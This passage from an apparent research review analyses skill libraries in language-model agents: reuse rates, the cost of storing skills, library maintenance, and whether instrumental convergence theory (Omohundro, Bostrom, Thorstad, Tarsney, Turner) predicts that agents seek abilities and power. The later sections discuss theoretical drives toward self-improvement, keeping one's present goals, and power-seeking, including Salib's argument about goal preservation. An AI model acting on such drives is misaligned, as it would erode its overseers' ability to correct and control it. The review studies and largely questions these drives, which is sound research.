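| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.55 | 72.9% | +6.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1.05 | 81.3% | +3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.50 | 60.8% | +2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.50 | 66.9% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.55 | 53.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 5.45 | 12.1% | −0.6 |
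| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 5.20 | 66.9% | −0.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.60 | 51.2% | −0.6 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 1.10 | 84.9% | −6.0 |

An agent has no skills to use on the first task in a family, so the highest possible use rate is 146 tasks out of 166, or 88%. GPT 5.3 Codex used its library on nearly every task where it could, and its performance also fell the most. Across the eleven models, the correlation between use rate and improvement is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Zhao and colleagues found that later tasks tend to inherit a stored mistake, as with the faulty checker in SEAR, so heavy use can do harm.

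They also conclude that a few well-revised skills work better than many narrow ones. In support of this, the three models with the largest libraries all did slightly worse with them, but GPT 5.3 Codex kept barely one skill per family and did worst of all. The agents' logs provide better evidence. Most models could write a skill, and the ones that improved were better at noticing and repairing faulty skills.

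One of their controls conflicts with *ContinualSkillBench*, where remembering earlier tasks worked as well as a library. When they put the full history of earlier tasks into Opus 4.6's prompt in place of skills, the model completed 51.0% of tasks, compared with 62.7% with no history and 71.1% with skills. Complete logs may be too long and cluttered for a model to use well, in which case a library would help by leaving most of them out, but this evidence comes from one control on one model.

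### Why some libraries get more use

Task similarity is the most consistently supported explanation. In *Memento-Skills*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one system on two sets of questions, starting from the same five basic skills each time. The system rewrites a skill that leads to a wrong answer and adds a new one if rewriting isn't enough. The library grew to 41 skills after 100 training questions from GAIA, a set of varied research and web tasks, and to 235 after 788 training questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers eight academic subjects.

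Both libraries grew by roughly one skill for every three training questions, but skills were reused less on GAIA than on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the skills refined on GAIA were never used on the 65 test questions, because few of those resembled a training question. On Humanity's Last Exam, skills refined on one biology question often helped with other biology questions. The larger training set for Humanity's Last Exam could account for some of this difference, as it makes a close match more likely.

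Even on GAIA, the system answered 66.0% of test questions correctly, compared with 52.3% for a version that couldn't improve its skills. If the library caused this difference of about nine questions, a minority of its skills accounted for it.

Results for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was tested in two of the studies, also hint that task similarity matters. The model wrote about 0.4 skills per task in *ContinualSkillBench*, where tasks in a stream vary, and 0.13 per task in SkillFlow, where tasks in a family share a workflow. The studies also gave different instructions for writing skills, but a model can more easily keep improving one skill when the next task requires the same steps.

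Stronger models are not reliably better at reuse. GPT-5.3-Codex was better at it than GPT-4o, and the weaker models that Lin and colleagues tested often left stored material unopened. But GPT-4o and o3-mini reused nothing in LEGO-Prover, like the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. In SkillFlow, two Qwen models wrote about the same number of skills per family, yet one used its library on 12% of tasks and the other on 67%. The harness may also matter, since the two OpenAI models in SkillFlow had the highest use rates and were the only ones that ran in OpenAI's Codex.

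Merging similar skills keeps a library small. In LAGO, it cut the number of specialists from 123 to about 80. Merging should also make the right skill easier to find, but that's harder to confirm because LAGO's tests didn't include a run with only merging turned off. Merging can also raise the reuse rate without changing what the agent does. If a library holds ten versions of a program and later tasks use only one of them, merging all ten raises the share of stored skills in use from 10% to 100%.

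Much of the gap between the highest and lowest figures comes from how the papers count reuse. LAGO's 84% is a share of retrievals, while LEGO-Prover's single reused lemma is a count of exact copies in finished proofs. A fair comparison would need the same measures for both, including how many different skills the agent used and whether they came from other tasks.

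## When is it worth storing another skill?

A stored skill uses computation even if no later task calls it, because the agent has to write it and each later search has one more entry to consider. Researchers encountered this problem in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules from its own problem solving and sometimes became slower as a result.

### The utility problem

PRODIGY solved problems such as stacking blocks or scheduling jobs in a workshop by searching through possible sequences of actions. It then analyzed why some of its choices had succeeded or failed, and turned these explanations into control rules about which actions to prefer or avoid. A good rule could save it from exploring a long dead end.

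PRODIGY had to compare every control rule with the current situation at every step of the search. Francis and Ram (1994) explain in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* that these checks could eventually take more time than the rules saved. Researchers call this the utility problem.

Suppose the program visits $C$ states without rules and $C'$ states with them. Looking up the possible actions costs $R_o$ per state, and checking the rules costs $R_c$ per state. Then the rules slow the program down when

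$$(C - C')\,R_o < C'\,R_c.$$

If the rules cut the search from 1,000 states to 100 and examining each state takes one unit of computation, they save 900 units. The program comes out ahead only if checking the rules takes less than nine units at each of the 100 remaining states. The saving is limited because the program must still visit the states on the way to the solution, but the computation spent on checking grows without limit if the program goes through its rules one by one and keeps adding more.

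Francis and Ram compared this with case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up a similar past problem and adapts its solution, much as JARVIS-1 does. Such a program searches its memory once per problem. In the example above, that search could take 900 units before the program lost its advantage, so its memory can be much larger.

Language-model agents can resemble either design. Voyager searches its library before it writes code, so it needs only a few searches per task. An agent whose prompt lists all its skills is closer to PRODIGY, because the model processes the whole list every time it chooses an action.

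### Minton's test

Steven Minton, who developed PRODIGY's learning component, proposed keeping only the rules that paid for themselves. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, wrote that the "cumulative benefits of applying the knowledge must outweigh the cumulative costs of testing" whether it applies. For a single rule, this means

$$\text{utility} = s \times f - m,$$

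where $s$ is the average saving when the rule applies, $f$ is how often it applies, and $m$ is the average cost of checking it. The program pays $m$ every time but gets $s$ only when the rule applies. A rule that saves a great deal can therefore fail the test if it applies too rarely, and a rule that saves little can pass if it is cheap to check.

PRODIGY estimated these quantities as it solved problems and discarded rules that took more time than they saved. It typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated, according to Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's book on the system (*Book Review*, 1991). With the rules it kept, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast, close to its speed with handwritten rules.

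Estimates of a rule's value could be wrong. Zito-Wolf points out that ineffective rules can be credited with some of the savings that good rules produce, which makes the good rules look worse. A rule's value also depends on which other rules the program has, and the definition of utility in *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) accounts for this. For example, a second program for making furnaces may be worth nothing to an agent that already has one, even if it works perfectly.

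### A worked example

Minton's test leaves out the cost of creating the rule, which matters when a language model has to write and debug a program. Suppose a skill takes 6 minutes to write, saves 10 minutes each time a task uses it, and adds 0.05 minutes of searching to every later task. Over 100 later tasks, it costs

$$6 + 100 \times 0.05 = 11 \text{ minutes}.$$

One use saves only 10 minutes, so the skill needs two uses to pay for itself.

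The agent doesn't know how often it will use the skill. Suppose there is a 20% chance it will use it eight times, saving 10 minutes each time, and an 80% chance it will never use it. The expected saving is $0.2 \times 8 \times 10 = 16$ minutes, which is 5 minutes more than storing the skill takes. The skill is therefore worth storing, even though four in five skills like it will go unused.

The table compares this skill with two others that have the same costs.

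| Expected use over 100 tasks | Expected saving | Cost | Expected net gain | Share of such skills ever used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of eight uses | 16 min | 11 min | +5 min | 20% |
| 10% chance of eight uses | 8 min | 11 min | −3 min | 10% |
| Certain to have exactly one use | 10 min | 11 min | −1 min | 100% |

A low reuse rate, like the roughly one fifth of stored skills that Opus 5's programs imported in SEAR, isn't enough to show over-accumulation, which means storing more skills than the expected uses justify. An agent that stores only skills of the first kind saves time overall even though 80% of its library goes unused. An agent can also over-accumulate while reusing everything it stores, as it would if it stored only skills of the third kind, which waste time even though every one gets used.

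The number of remaining tasks also matters. If the agent has only 20 tasks left and would use the first skill at the same rate, the expected saving falls to 3.2 minutes and the time spent on the skill falls to 7 minutes. The skill breaks even at about 55 tasks. Zhang similarly points out that published results from a mature library may not show how much work it would take to build a new one for a short series of tasks.

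Two changes to the example make it worthwhile to store skills that are less likely to be useful. The first is that the agent may have to write the program anyway to complete its current task, as Voyager does. The 6 minutes are then already spent, and the only cost of keeping the program is 5 minutes of searching, so a single use pays for it. (Turning the program into a general function may take extra work, which does count.)

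Second, the agent may be able to delete skills. Suppose it removes any skill that it hasn't used within 20 tasks, and that useful skills always get their first use by then. An unused skill then wastes 7 minutes instead of 11, so a skill is worth storing if it has about a 9% chance of being used eight times, rather than about 14%. An agent that prunes its library well can therefore add more skills.

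To show that an agent stores too many skills, researchers would need to know what uses it could reasonably expect for each skill when it stored it. Counts from a finished run show only what happened. A better experiment would vary how many similar tasks the agent can expect, and make storing a skill use up time or tokens that the agent could use for something else. If the agent stored just as many skills when they could help with few later tasks, the amount it stored would not depend on the benefit. Researchers would still have to rule out a storage rule in the harness as the cause, and check whether the agent had misjudged how many tasks were coming.

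### What a larger library costs

The search time of 0.05 minutes is invented, and language-model agents often spend little time searching because comparing a few thousand embeddings is fast. A bigger concern is that the agent may overlook the right skill.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, tested the effect of library size by installing 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills in Claude Code, always including the relevant skill and choosing the rest at random. The model saw only each skill's name and short description until it opened the skill's file. With one skill installed, the models mostly opened it when they should. Performance fell visibly with ten skills, especially for weaker models, and changed little between 10 and 30.

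In most of the failures, the model opened no skill. It rarely chose the wrong one, and did so mainly when a skill had a broad description that overlapped with others, such as one for software architecture. In a separate comparison, the researchers put the full text of the relevant skill into the prompt from the start. Models were then more likely to use the skill but followed it about as well as when they had opened the file themselves, so the weak point seems to be the decision to open a skill.

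Most of this loss came from going from one skill to ten, and the next 20 added almost none, so the loss per skill isn't fixed. But adding skills can't remain almost harmless indefinitely. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes a test with larger artificial libraries, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to name the one skill that matched a request. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, accuracy was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256.

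The losses probably begin later in that test because the model had to name a skill and couldn't ignore them all. Both models are also old now. According to the same survey, the point at which accuracy drops depends on how long the descriptions are, how distinct the skills are and how good the search is.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) also reports missed calls. Agents loaded fewer skills as their libraries grew, even though the relevant ones were still there. Hiding only the descriptions of irrelevant skills restored most of the loading, which suggests that those descriptions caused the drop. Choosing a short list of skills in advance also helped, but the list can leave out a skill that the agent needs later in the task.

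Some agents pick the wrong skill when similar ones are available. In *SkillCoach* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for selecting skills fell from 98 to 78 when researchers added distracting skills, though the model still followed instructions well.

A good search can avoid much of this cost. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no skills, a whole library in the prompt, and only the three most relevant skills:

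| Skills in the prompt | Codex: tasks passed | Codex: input tokens per attempt | Gemini: tasks passed | Gemini: input tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 0.94 million | 25.8% | 0.99 million |
| Whole library | 29.3% | 1.27 million | 38.7% | 1.33 million |
| Three retrieved | 44.0% | 1.09 million | 41.8% | 1.14 million |

For Codex, loading the whole library gave about a third of the benefit of retrieving three skills, and used more tokens. For Gemini, the two approaches differed by only about three points. The downside of an extra skill therefore depends heavily on the model and on how much of the library the harness shows it.

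Using a skill can also have drawbacks. *SkillsInjector* (2026) found that most skills raised the pass rate but made the agent exchange more messages per task, while a minority lowered the pass rate despite looking relevant. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which a model opened the relevant skill and compared them with runs of the same model on the same task without a library. Models did better with the skill than without it when they followed it closely, but worse when they followed it only partly.

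Han and colleagues' explanation is that a model can commit to a skill's tools or format without completing the procedure. That is plausible, but a run that fails for another reason may also leave the procedure half-finished. The comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The fall of 21 points

In the follow-up to *SkillsBench* that Zhang reviews, Song and Wei (2026) expanded small sets of helpful skills to a library of 202, and the pass rate fell by 21 percentage points.

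They selected 38 combinations of task and model, from two models, in which every skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Agents that begin with an ideal set of skills have more to lose than agents with an ordinary one, so the 21 points aren't an estimate of the typical effect of a large library.

Luck may also have enlarged the drop in pass rate. Some skills will pass a 4-point threshold because the runs with them happened to go well. If Song and Wei also used those runs as their baseline, the pass rate would probably have dropped somewhat even if they had rerun the same small sets. Zhang notes that Song and Wei don't state in the version he examined whether they used separate runs.

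Song and Wei attribute 14 points of the loss to changes in which skills the agents called, with a 95% interval from 6 to 26 points. They attribute the other 7 points to agents doing worse even when they made the same calls, but the 95% interval runs from a 13-point gain to a 25-point loss, so this part of the loss may not exist. The first part agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that agents with larger libraries often fail to call the right skill.

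### Rules that limit growth

Voyager adds every program that passes its check. Other systems also require evidence that a new entry will be useful, or remove entries later.

DreamCoder, a program that learns to write other programs, adds a function only if doing so makes the library and the solutions shorter in total. It alternates between solving tasks and looking for fragments that its solutions have in common (Ellis and colleagues, 2020, *DreamCoder*). *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

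$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library}),$$

where $L$ is length and the second term adds up the lengths of the solutions when they can call the library's functions.

Suppose a fragment is 10 symbols long and a call to it takes 2. If it occurs in three solutions, writing it out each time takes 30 symbols. Storing it once and calling it three times takes 16, so DreamCoder adds it. If it occurs in only one solution, storing it would increase the total from 10 symbols to 12, so DreamCoder leaves it out. Most of LEGO-Prover's lemmas would fail this test because they appeared in at most one solution.

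The rule also makes later tasks easier, because DreamCoder favours short programs when it searches for a solution, and a new function can turn a long program into a short one. But length is a poor measure of how hard a skill was to discover. SEAR's routine for pinching a banana across its long axis may take few lines, yet a robot agent could need many attempts to get it right. DreamCoder's rule would also reject a skill that had solved only one task, even if the agent had good reason to expect many similar tasks.

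Agents that work on websites or documents use other admission rules. ASI, a web agent that Zhang reviews, checks that the task was completed, that the agent called the new skill, and that the call changed something on the page, so it doesn't store a program that was merely present when a task succeeded. In *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026), one method of writing skills keeps a skill only if a test run improved with it. Another updates a similar skill, if it finds one, instead of adding a duplicate. Given the same records of an agent's attempts, the same model and the same harness, the methods produced libraries ranging from 3 to 23 skills.

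Test runs are noisy, so it is risky to reject or delete individual skills based on them. Zhang gives an example in which a skill has no effect and every attempt has a 50% chance of success. If an agent makes three attempts with the skill and three without it, the attempts with the skill will do worse about 34% of the time. A rule that deleted every skill with a worse result would remove about a third of these ineffective skills by chance, along with some useful ones.

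When a skill appears to lower scores on a task, the loss may often be noise. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed 8,769 attempts from *SkillsBench*, a benchmark whose results had led other researchers to propose removing skills that seemed to lower scores. Skills significantly improved scores on 30 of the 83 tasks that could be examined and significantly lowered them on none. Some skills could still cause small losses, but these data don't identify which ones to delete.

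Testing the library as a whole takes less data. In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry proposed adding every rule until performance worsened on a separate set of test problems. Two of their programs, one of which parsed sentences, were fastest after learning from three or four problems and slowed down as they learned from more. A program that only stacked towers of two blocks learned everything it needed from the first problem. When the towers varied in height, rules from the harder problems misled it on the easier ones. The best size of a library therefore depends on how varied the tasks are.

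### Maintaining a library

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) instead cleans up a library after skills have entered it. (This is a different Song from the author of the study with 202 skills.) It describes each skill by its preconditions, procedure, outputs, checks on the result, and known failure modes. The system merges skills that do the same thing, repairs ones that often fail, and adds missing checks. It retires a rarely used skill only if the library contains a duplicate.

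That condition fits the worked example. A rarely used skill can still be useful, but if it duplicates another skill, the agent loses almost nothing by deleting it.

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. With a library of 200 skills, the full system, which also plans how to combine skills, succeeded on 79.5% of tasks. Without maintenance it succeeded on 71.9%. Switching off only the merging of duplicates also gave 71.9%, and switching off only the retirement of skills gave 73.2%. Removing other actions lowered the success rate much further, to 55.9% without repairs, 38.0% without added checks, and 13.2% without adapters, which convert one skill's output into the form the next one needs. These losses exceed the loss from removing maintenance altogether, probably because the planner also uses repairs, checks and adapters while it works on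 a task.

The benefit was much smaller when Song and colleagues gave the cleaned library to seven other agents, whose success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. An agent that searches by both keywords and embeddings gained the most, while one that receives the whole library as text gained nothing. Even a small gain may be worthwhile, because maintaining 2,000 skills took less than a second and almost no calls to a language model.

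The researchers also expanded the library from 200 skills to 2,000, mostly by adding deliberately damaged copies. SkillOps's score stayed at about 80%, while that of the agent that combined keywords and embeddings fell from 43.4% to 35.9%. SkillOps had an advantage, because it received details of each task in advance that the other agents had to work out. It was also designed to find damaged copies like these. A real library may contain skills that overlap in subtler ways, which Song and colleagues acknowledge their simple rules can miss. The researchers scored every plan by comparing it with a reference answer, so a different plan that would have worked counted as a failure.

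The score of another agent, which has a language model rank the skills, fell only from 51.0% to 49.4% after the same tenfold expansion. An agent that filters its library well when choosing a skill may therefore gain little from cleaning the library beforehand.

Voyager's rule of storing every success can be defended, because the program is already written, storing it takes little extra work, and Voyager's search usually found the relevant program. Its weakness is that Voyager never reconsiders whether a stored skill is worth keeping. PRODIGY also generated far more rules than it needed, but it kept checking whether each one saved more time than it took to use.

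## What does instrumental convergence predict about gaining abilities?

PRODIGY's developers programmed it to discard rules that took more time than they saved. The theory of instrumental convergence is about what agents would do without such programming. It holds that agents with very different final goals (things they pursue for their own sake) have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals (things they pursue as a means to something else). Gaining abilities is a standard example, along with staying in existence and acquiring resources.

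### Omohundro's case for self-improvement

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If powerful enough, the robot could change its own software as well as move pieces. A better search algorithm would help it in every later game, so improving itself would be among its best actions. Omohundro expected the same of systems with almost any goal.

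A faulty change could also alter the robot's goal, which would be a disaster by its present standards. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves carefully before making changes, but still to make them.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explained the economics. An efficiency improvement has a one-time cost and brings benefits for the rest of the system's life, so it is better to make it early. The same is true of a saved program for making furnaces. But Omohundro also described a limit, which he called the "resource balance principle". A rational system divides its resources so that a little more would add the same amount to its expected utility wherever it went. (Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up.) For an agent that divides its time between its library and its current task, this means

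$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial r_{\text{library}}} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial r_{\text{task}}},$$

where $U$ is expected utility and $r$ is the time spent on each. If another minute on the library would add less than another minute on the task, the agent is saving too much. Omohundro explicitly applied the principle to storage for memories. His argument therefore implies that a rational agent stops adding to its library when its time or storage would do more good elsewhere.

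### Bostrom's thesis and its limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals are convergent because reaching them would "increase the chances" of an agent achieving its final goal, across many different final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals.

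Two of Bostrom's five categories of instrumental goals concern abilities. Cognitive enhancement means improving rationality and intelligence, which helps an agent make better decisions. Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into things the agent values, including faster algorithms if the agent is software.

Bostrom thought that whether an agent has reason to improve its reasoning or gain knowledge depends on its situation and goals. He saw no general reason for an agent to seek cognitive enhancement that it can't use. For example, a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but an agent that never bets loses little by not fixing them. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. If knowledge takes time to acquire or space to store, an agent may prefer to have less. Some agents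 may also have a final goal that involves not knowing something, or may benefit from ignorance when dealing with others.

His example of an animal that cuts back is the sea squirt. Its larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, because it no longer needs to process as much information. (Bostrom compares this to academics who get tenure.)

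In another note, he lists reasons why even a superintelligent agent without serious rivals might not develop a technology:

- It foresees no use for the technology.
- The technology would cost too much for the benefit it is likely to bring, or the benefit would come too late for an agent that cares mainly about the near future.
- One of the agent's final goals rules out that kind of technology.
- The agent isn't sure it will remain stable, and the technology could threaten its stability or make a collapse worse.
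- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology.

The first two apply directly to skills. Bostrom also notes that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake. A program that the agent is certain never to call is equally useless. Both he and Omohundro extend this reasoning to an agent's description of its own goals. If part of that description takes a lot of space to store and is unlikely to matter, the agent has reason to delete it. Such an agent would surely also delete a program it never uses, such as one for catching fish.

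Bostrom describes cases of unlimited growth, but they depend on unusual conditions. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count, as long as doing so did not sacrifice anything else it valued. A superintelligence could keep colonising space despite steeply diminishing returns, because self-reproducing probes would let it expand further with very little additional effort. An agent with nearly unlimited goals would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked.

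The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that an agent will build up an ordinary skill library only as far as it expects to use it. The agent should keep storing skills indefinitely only if useful tasks keep coming or storage takes almost no resources. A library that levels off is therefore not evidence against the thesis, and unlimited growth doesn't automatically support it.

### Ideal agents and actual agents

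The path from a useful ability to an agent that acquires it has several steps:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve it.
2. More ability would improve its chances of reaching that goal.
3. The agent can gain the ability and recognises that it would help.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.
5. Nothing else that the agent values outweighs the benefit.

The first step describes an ideal agent, which real systems may resemble only roughly. The second step is about which means serve which ends, and it can be true even if no agent acts on it. The last three steps depend on the particular agent and its situation. Bostrom mostly considers superintelligent agents because he thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them.

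In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from "Goal Realization", the claim that certain things help agents reach their goals, to "Goal Pursuit", the claim that agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent might decline to save a skill because its user asked it not to leave files behind.

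The agent must also be able to consider an action before it can choose it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves its designers defined, so more computing power won't make it look for ways to win outside that set. This is a good objection to Omohundro's example if the robot is an ordinary chess program. It is weaker against an agent that can write files and run code, because such an agent can already act to improve its own tools.

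Voyager is closer to the chess program in this respect, because GPT-4 cannot choose whether the harness keeps a program. Only agents that can choose what to keep, such as those in *ContinualSkillBench*, can show whether a model pursues new abilities rather than just benefiting from them.

The word "increase" in Bostrom's thesis also needs a point of comparison. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. The comparison chosen matters for skill libraries because an agent may do better with a saved skill than if it had sat idle, but worse than if it had spent the same time on its task. Only the second comparison gives the agent a reason not to store the skill.

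### Would agents with random goals seek abilities?

Bostrom supports his thesis with examples and informal reasoning. Several philosophers have since tried to make "a wide range of final goals" precise by considering agents whose goals are random.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds only biases, where an agent is biased towards an option if it is more likely to choose it than it would be by picking at random. With four options, a 26% chance of choosing one is a bias, so a bias can be far too weak to predict what an agent will do. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later. Self-improvement itself isn't one of the three, though a skill that makes new things possible would fall under the last.

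Many different plans can begin with gaining the same ability. If an agent has ten complete plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine begin with learning to make an iron pickaxe, there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins that way. Responding to this kind of example, Gallow agreed that an agent is somewhat biased towards actions that open up more plans. But such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which creates a bias against them, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger in a given case. For a reliable skill, the two biases may favor the same action, because a program that has worked many times can make the outcome more predictable.

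Gallow suggests that critics look at how he spreads probabilities over possible desires, and this is the weakest part of his argument as it applies to skills. Skills are worth storing largely because agents want similar things repeatedly. An agent that wants a diamond in one forest, for example, will usually want one in the next. Gallow's model instead treats the value of each outcome as independent of the value of others.

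*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives more support to instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An agent gains power if it can still choose every lottery it could before, plus some new ones. He proves that an agent with a random utility function, which is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, will more often than not choose an option that gives it more power in this sense.

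Now suppose an agent can save a program for free and ignore it later if it likes. Every lottery it could choose without the program is still available with it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{skip}) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(\text{save}).$$

If the program also makes new lotteries available, a randomly selected agent is more likely to save it than not, though the difference may be small. For example, if the program helps with 20% of possible goals, and agents with the other 80% choose at random because they don't care, 60% of agents will save it. Tarsney makes a similar argument for free information, which he takes to include cognitive improvements that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has.

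However, the argument fails if saving the program uses time or other resources. If the program takes ten minutes to write, an agent that skips it can spend that time on something else, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Saving a program may do harm even when it uses no resources, since the models that Han and colleagues tested overlooked relevant skills more often with ten skills installed than with one.

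Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer, because agents with different goals want different kinds of power. An agent that would be happy with nearly any outcome mainly wants to avoid a few disasters, while one that dislikes nearly every outcome wants a better chance of the few good ones. He concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which almost any agent would want. It may reveal little about agents that face ordinary trade-offs, such as a Minecraft agent choosing between saving a program and looking for iron.

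Thorstad's main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. If the agent assigns a different value to each of these four states, counting shutdown, then the best state is in the room in three quarters of the possible arrangements of those values. In this sense, "most" goals are better served by entering the room and, more generally, by keeping options open.

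Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it actually has, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random either, so counting possible goals doesn't predict which goals real systems will have.

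He also shows that the number of options depends on how we describe them. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most goals favour counting sheep. A sensible agent would treat those states as nearly identical, so simply counting states tells us little. Skill libraries have the same problem. Ten nearly identical furnace programs count as ten options, but an agent that needs a furnace gains almost nothing from having more than one.

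Much of the rest of Thorstad's criticism concerns catastrophe. He argues that the theorem does not show that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and that power in Turner's sense could equally help an agent benefit people. An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), raised five challenges to such theorems. These points don't settle the much more modest question of whether agents store useful skills. When a user states the agent's goal in a prompt, researchers can check whether a skill would help with that goal without assuming anything about randomly chosen goals. But observing agents that all have similar goals can't establish that the thesis holds for almost any goal.

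### Is a skill library cognitive enhancement?

When an agent saves a program, the model's weights stay the same. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. A program for smelting iron doesn't make the model generally better at any of these. The program fits better under what Bostrom calls technological perfection, because it turns the same inputs into ingots with less effort.

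Some stored skills come closer to cognitive enhancement. Examples are Opus 5's notes on why measuring something is better than making assumptions about it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's guide to working out which figure is needed to answer a financial question. Each could improve judgement on many tasks. With such notes in the prompt, the agent as a whole may reason better than the model would alone. Whether that counts as enhancement depends on whether we are describing the model or the agent.

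Omohundro's account covers libraries more easily. He considered an AI system whose designers had made it averse to changing its own source code, and suggested that it might add "an interpreted layer" on top and change that instead. A library of programs on top of fixed weights is much like this, although Voyager's designers built the layer themselves.

The label makes little difference to how much an agent should store, since Bostrom weighs benefits against drawbacks in both categories, but it matters more for risk. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. An agent that retrains itself may end up with different goals, because training can teach a system to pursue something that merely correlated with reward, and the agent has no easy way to copy its present goals into the new version. Copying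 itself avoids retraining, but if the agent's goal is to make paperclips *itself*, each copy is a rival. Salib considers faster hardware safer, though it might also change the agent's priorities.

Saving a program carries less of this risk because it doesn't change the weights, and the agent can read, test and delete the program. If Salib is right, cautious agents should prefer libraries to retraining. Stored material can still do damage. Later sessions inherited mistakes from SEAR's faulty checker, which made the agent worse at its task but didn't give it a new one.

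### Three reasons to keep storing

An agent may store skills because someone told it to, because stored skills serve its goal, or because it values storing for itself. To see how the last two differ, let $B(n)$ be the expected benefit of a skill when $n$ tasks remain, $c$ the cost of storing it, and $v$ any value the agent places on storing for its own sake. The agent stores the skill if

$$B(n) + v > c.$$

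An agent that stores only to serve its goal has $v = 0$. On its last task, $B(0) = 0$, so it won't store anything if $c > 0$. An agent that values storing for its own sake will still store on its last task if $v > c$. It may have other goals too, so it can still respond to $c$, but it will accept a higher $c$ than the future uses justify.

An agent that was told to store skills doesn't need to make that calculation. If it just obeys, it will keep storing skills whatever resources this takes, within the instruction's limits, and stop when someone withdraws the instruction. If the harness stores the skills, the model's goals don't affect whether a skill gets stored.

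| Why the agent stores | Storing costs more | Few tasks remain | Its task goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was told to | Keeps storing | Keeps storing, even on the last task | Keeps storing while the instruction stands |
| Storing serves its goal | Stores less, and stops when the cost exceeds the expected benefit | Stores less, and nothing costly on the last task | Stores whatever helps with the new goal, which may be nothing |
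| It values storing for itself | Stores less, but more than future use justifies | Keeps storing, even on the last task | Keeps storing |

The skill in the earlier worked example was worth storing only if at least about 55 tasks remained. With 100 tasks left, all three agents would store it (the third might also store less promising skills), so watching the library grow wouldn't distinguish them. With 20 left, the agent that stores skills to serve its goal would skip it. The other two might both store it, but removing the instruction would separate them.

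These tests work only if storing uses up something the agent needs. Otherwise, even an agent with no interest in skills for their own sake has little reason to stop storing them, just as Bostrom's paperclip maker has no reason to stop checking. The wording of the instruction also matters, because an agent told to save *useful* skills has to estimate future use. If it is obedient, it would respond to the resources storing uses and the number of remaining tasks much like the second agent in the table.

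Another test is to give the agent free access to a reliable skill library written by someone else. Bostrom's point about expert advice implies that an agent that stores skills only because they are useful should then stop building its own library. An agent that values storing skills as an end in itself would continue.

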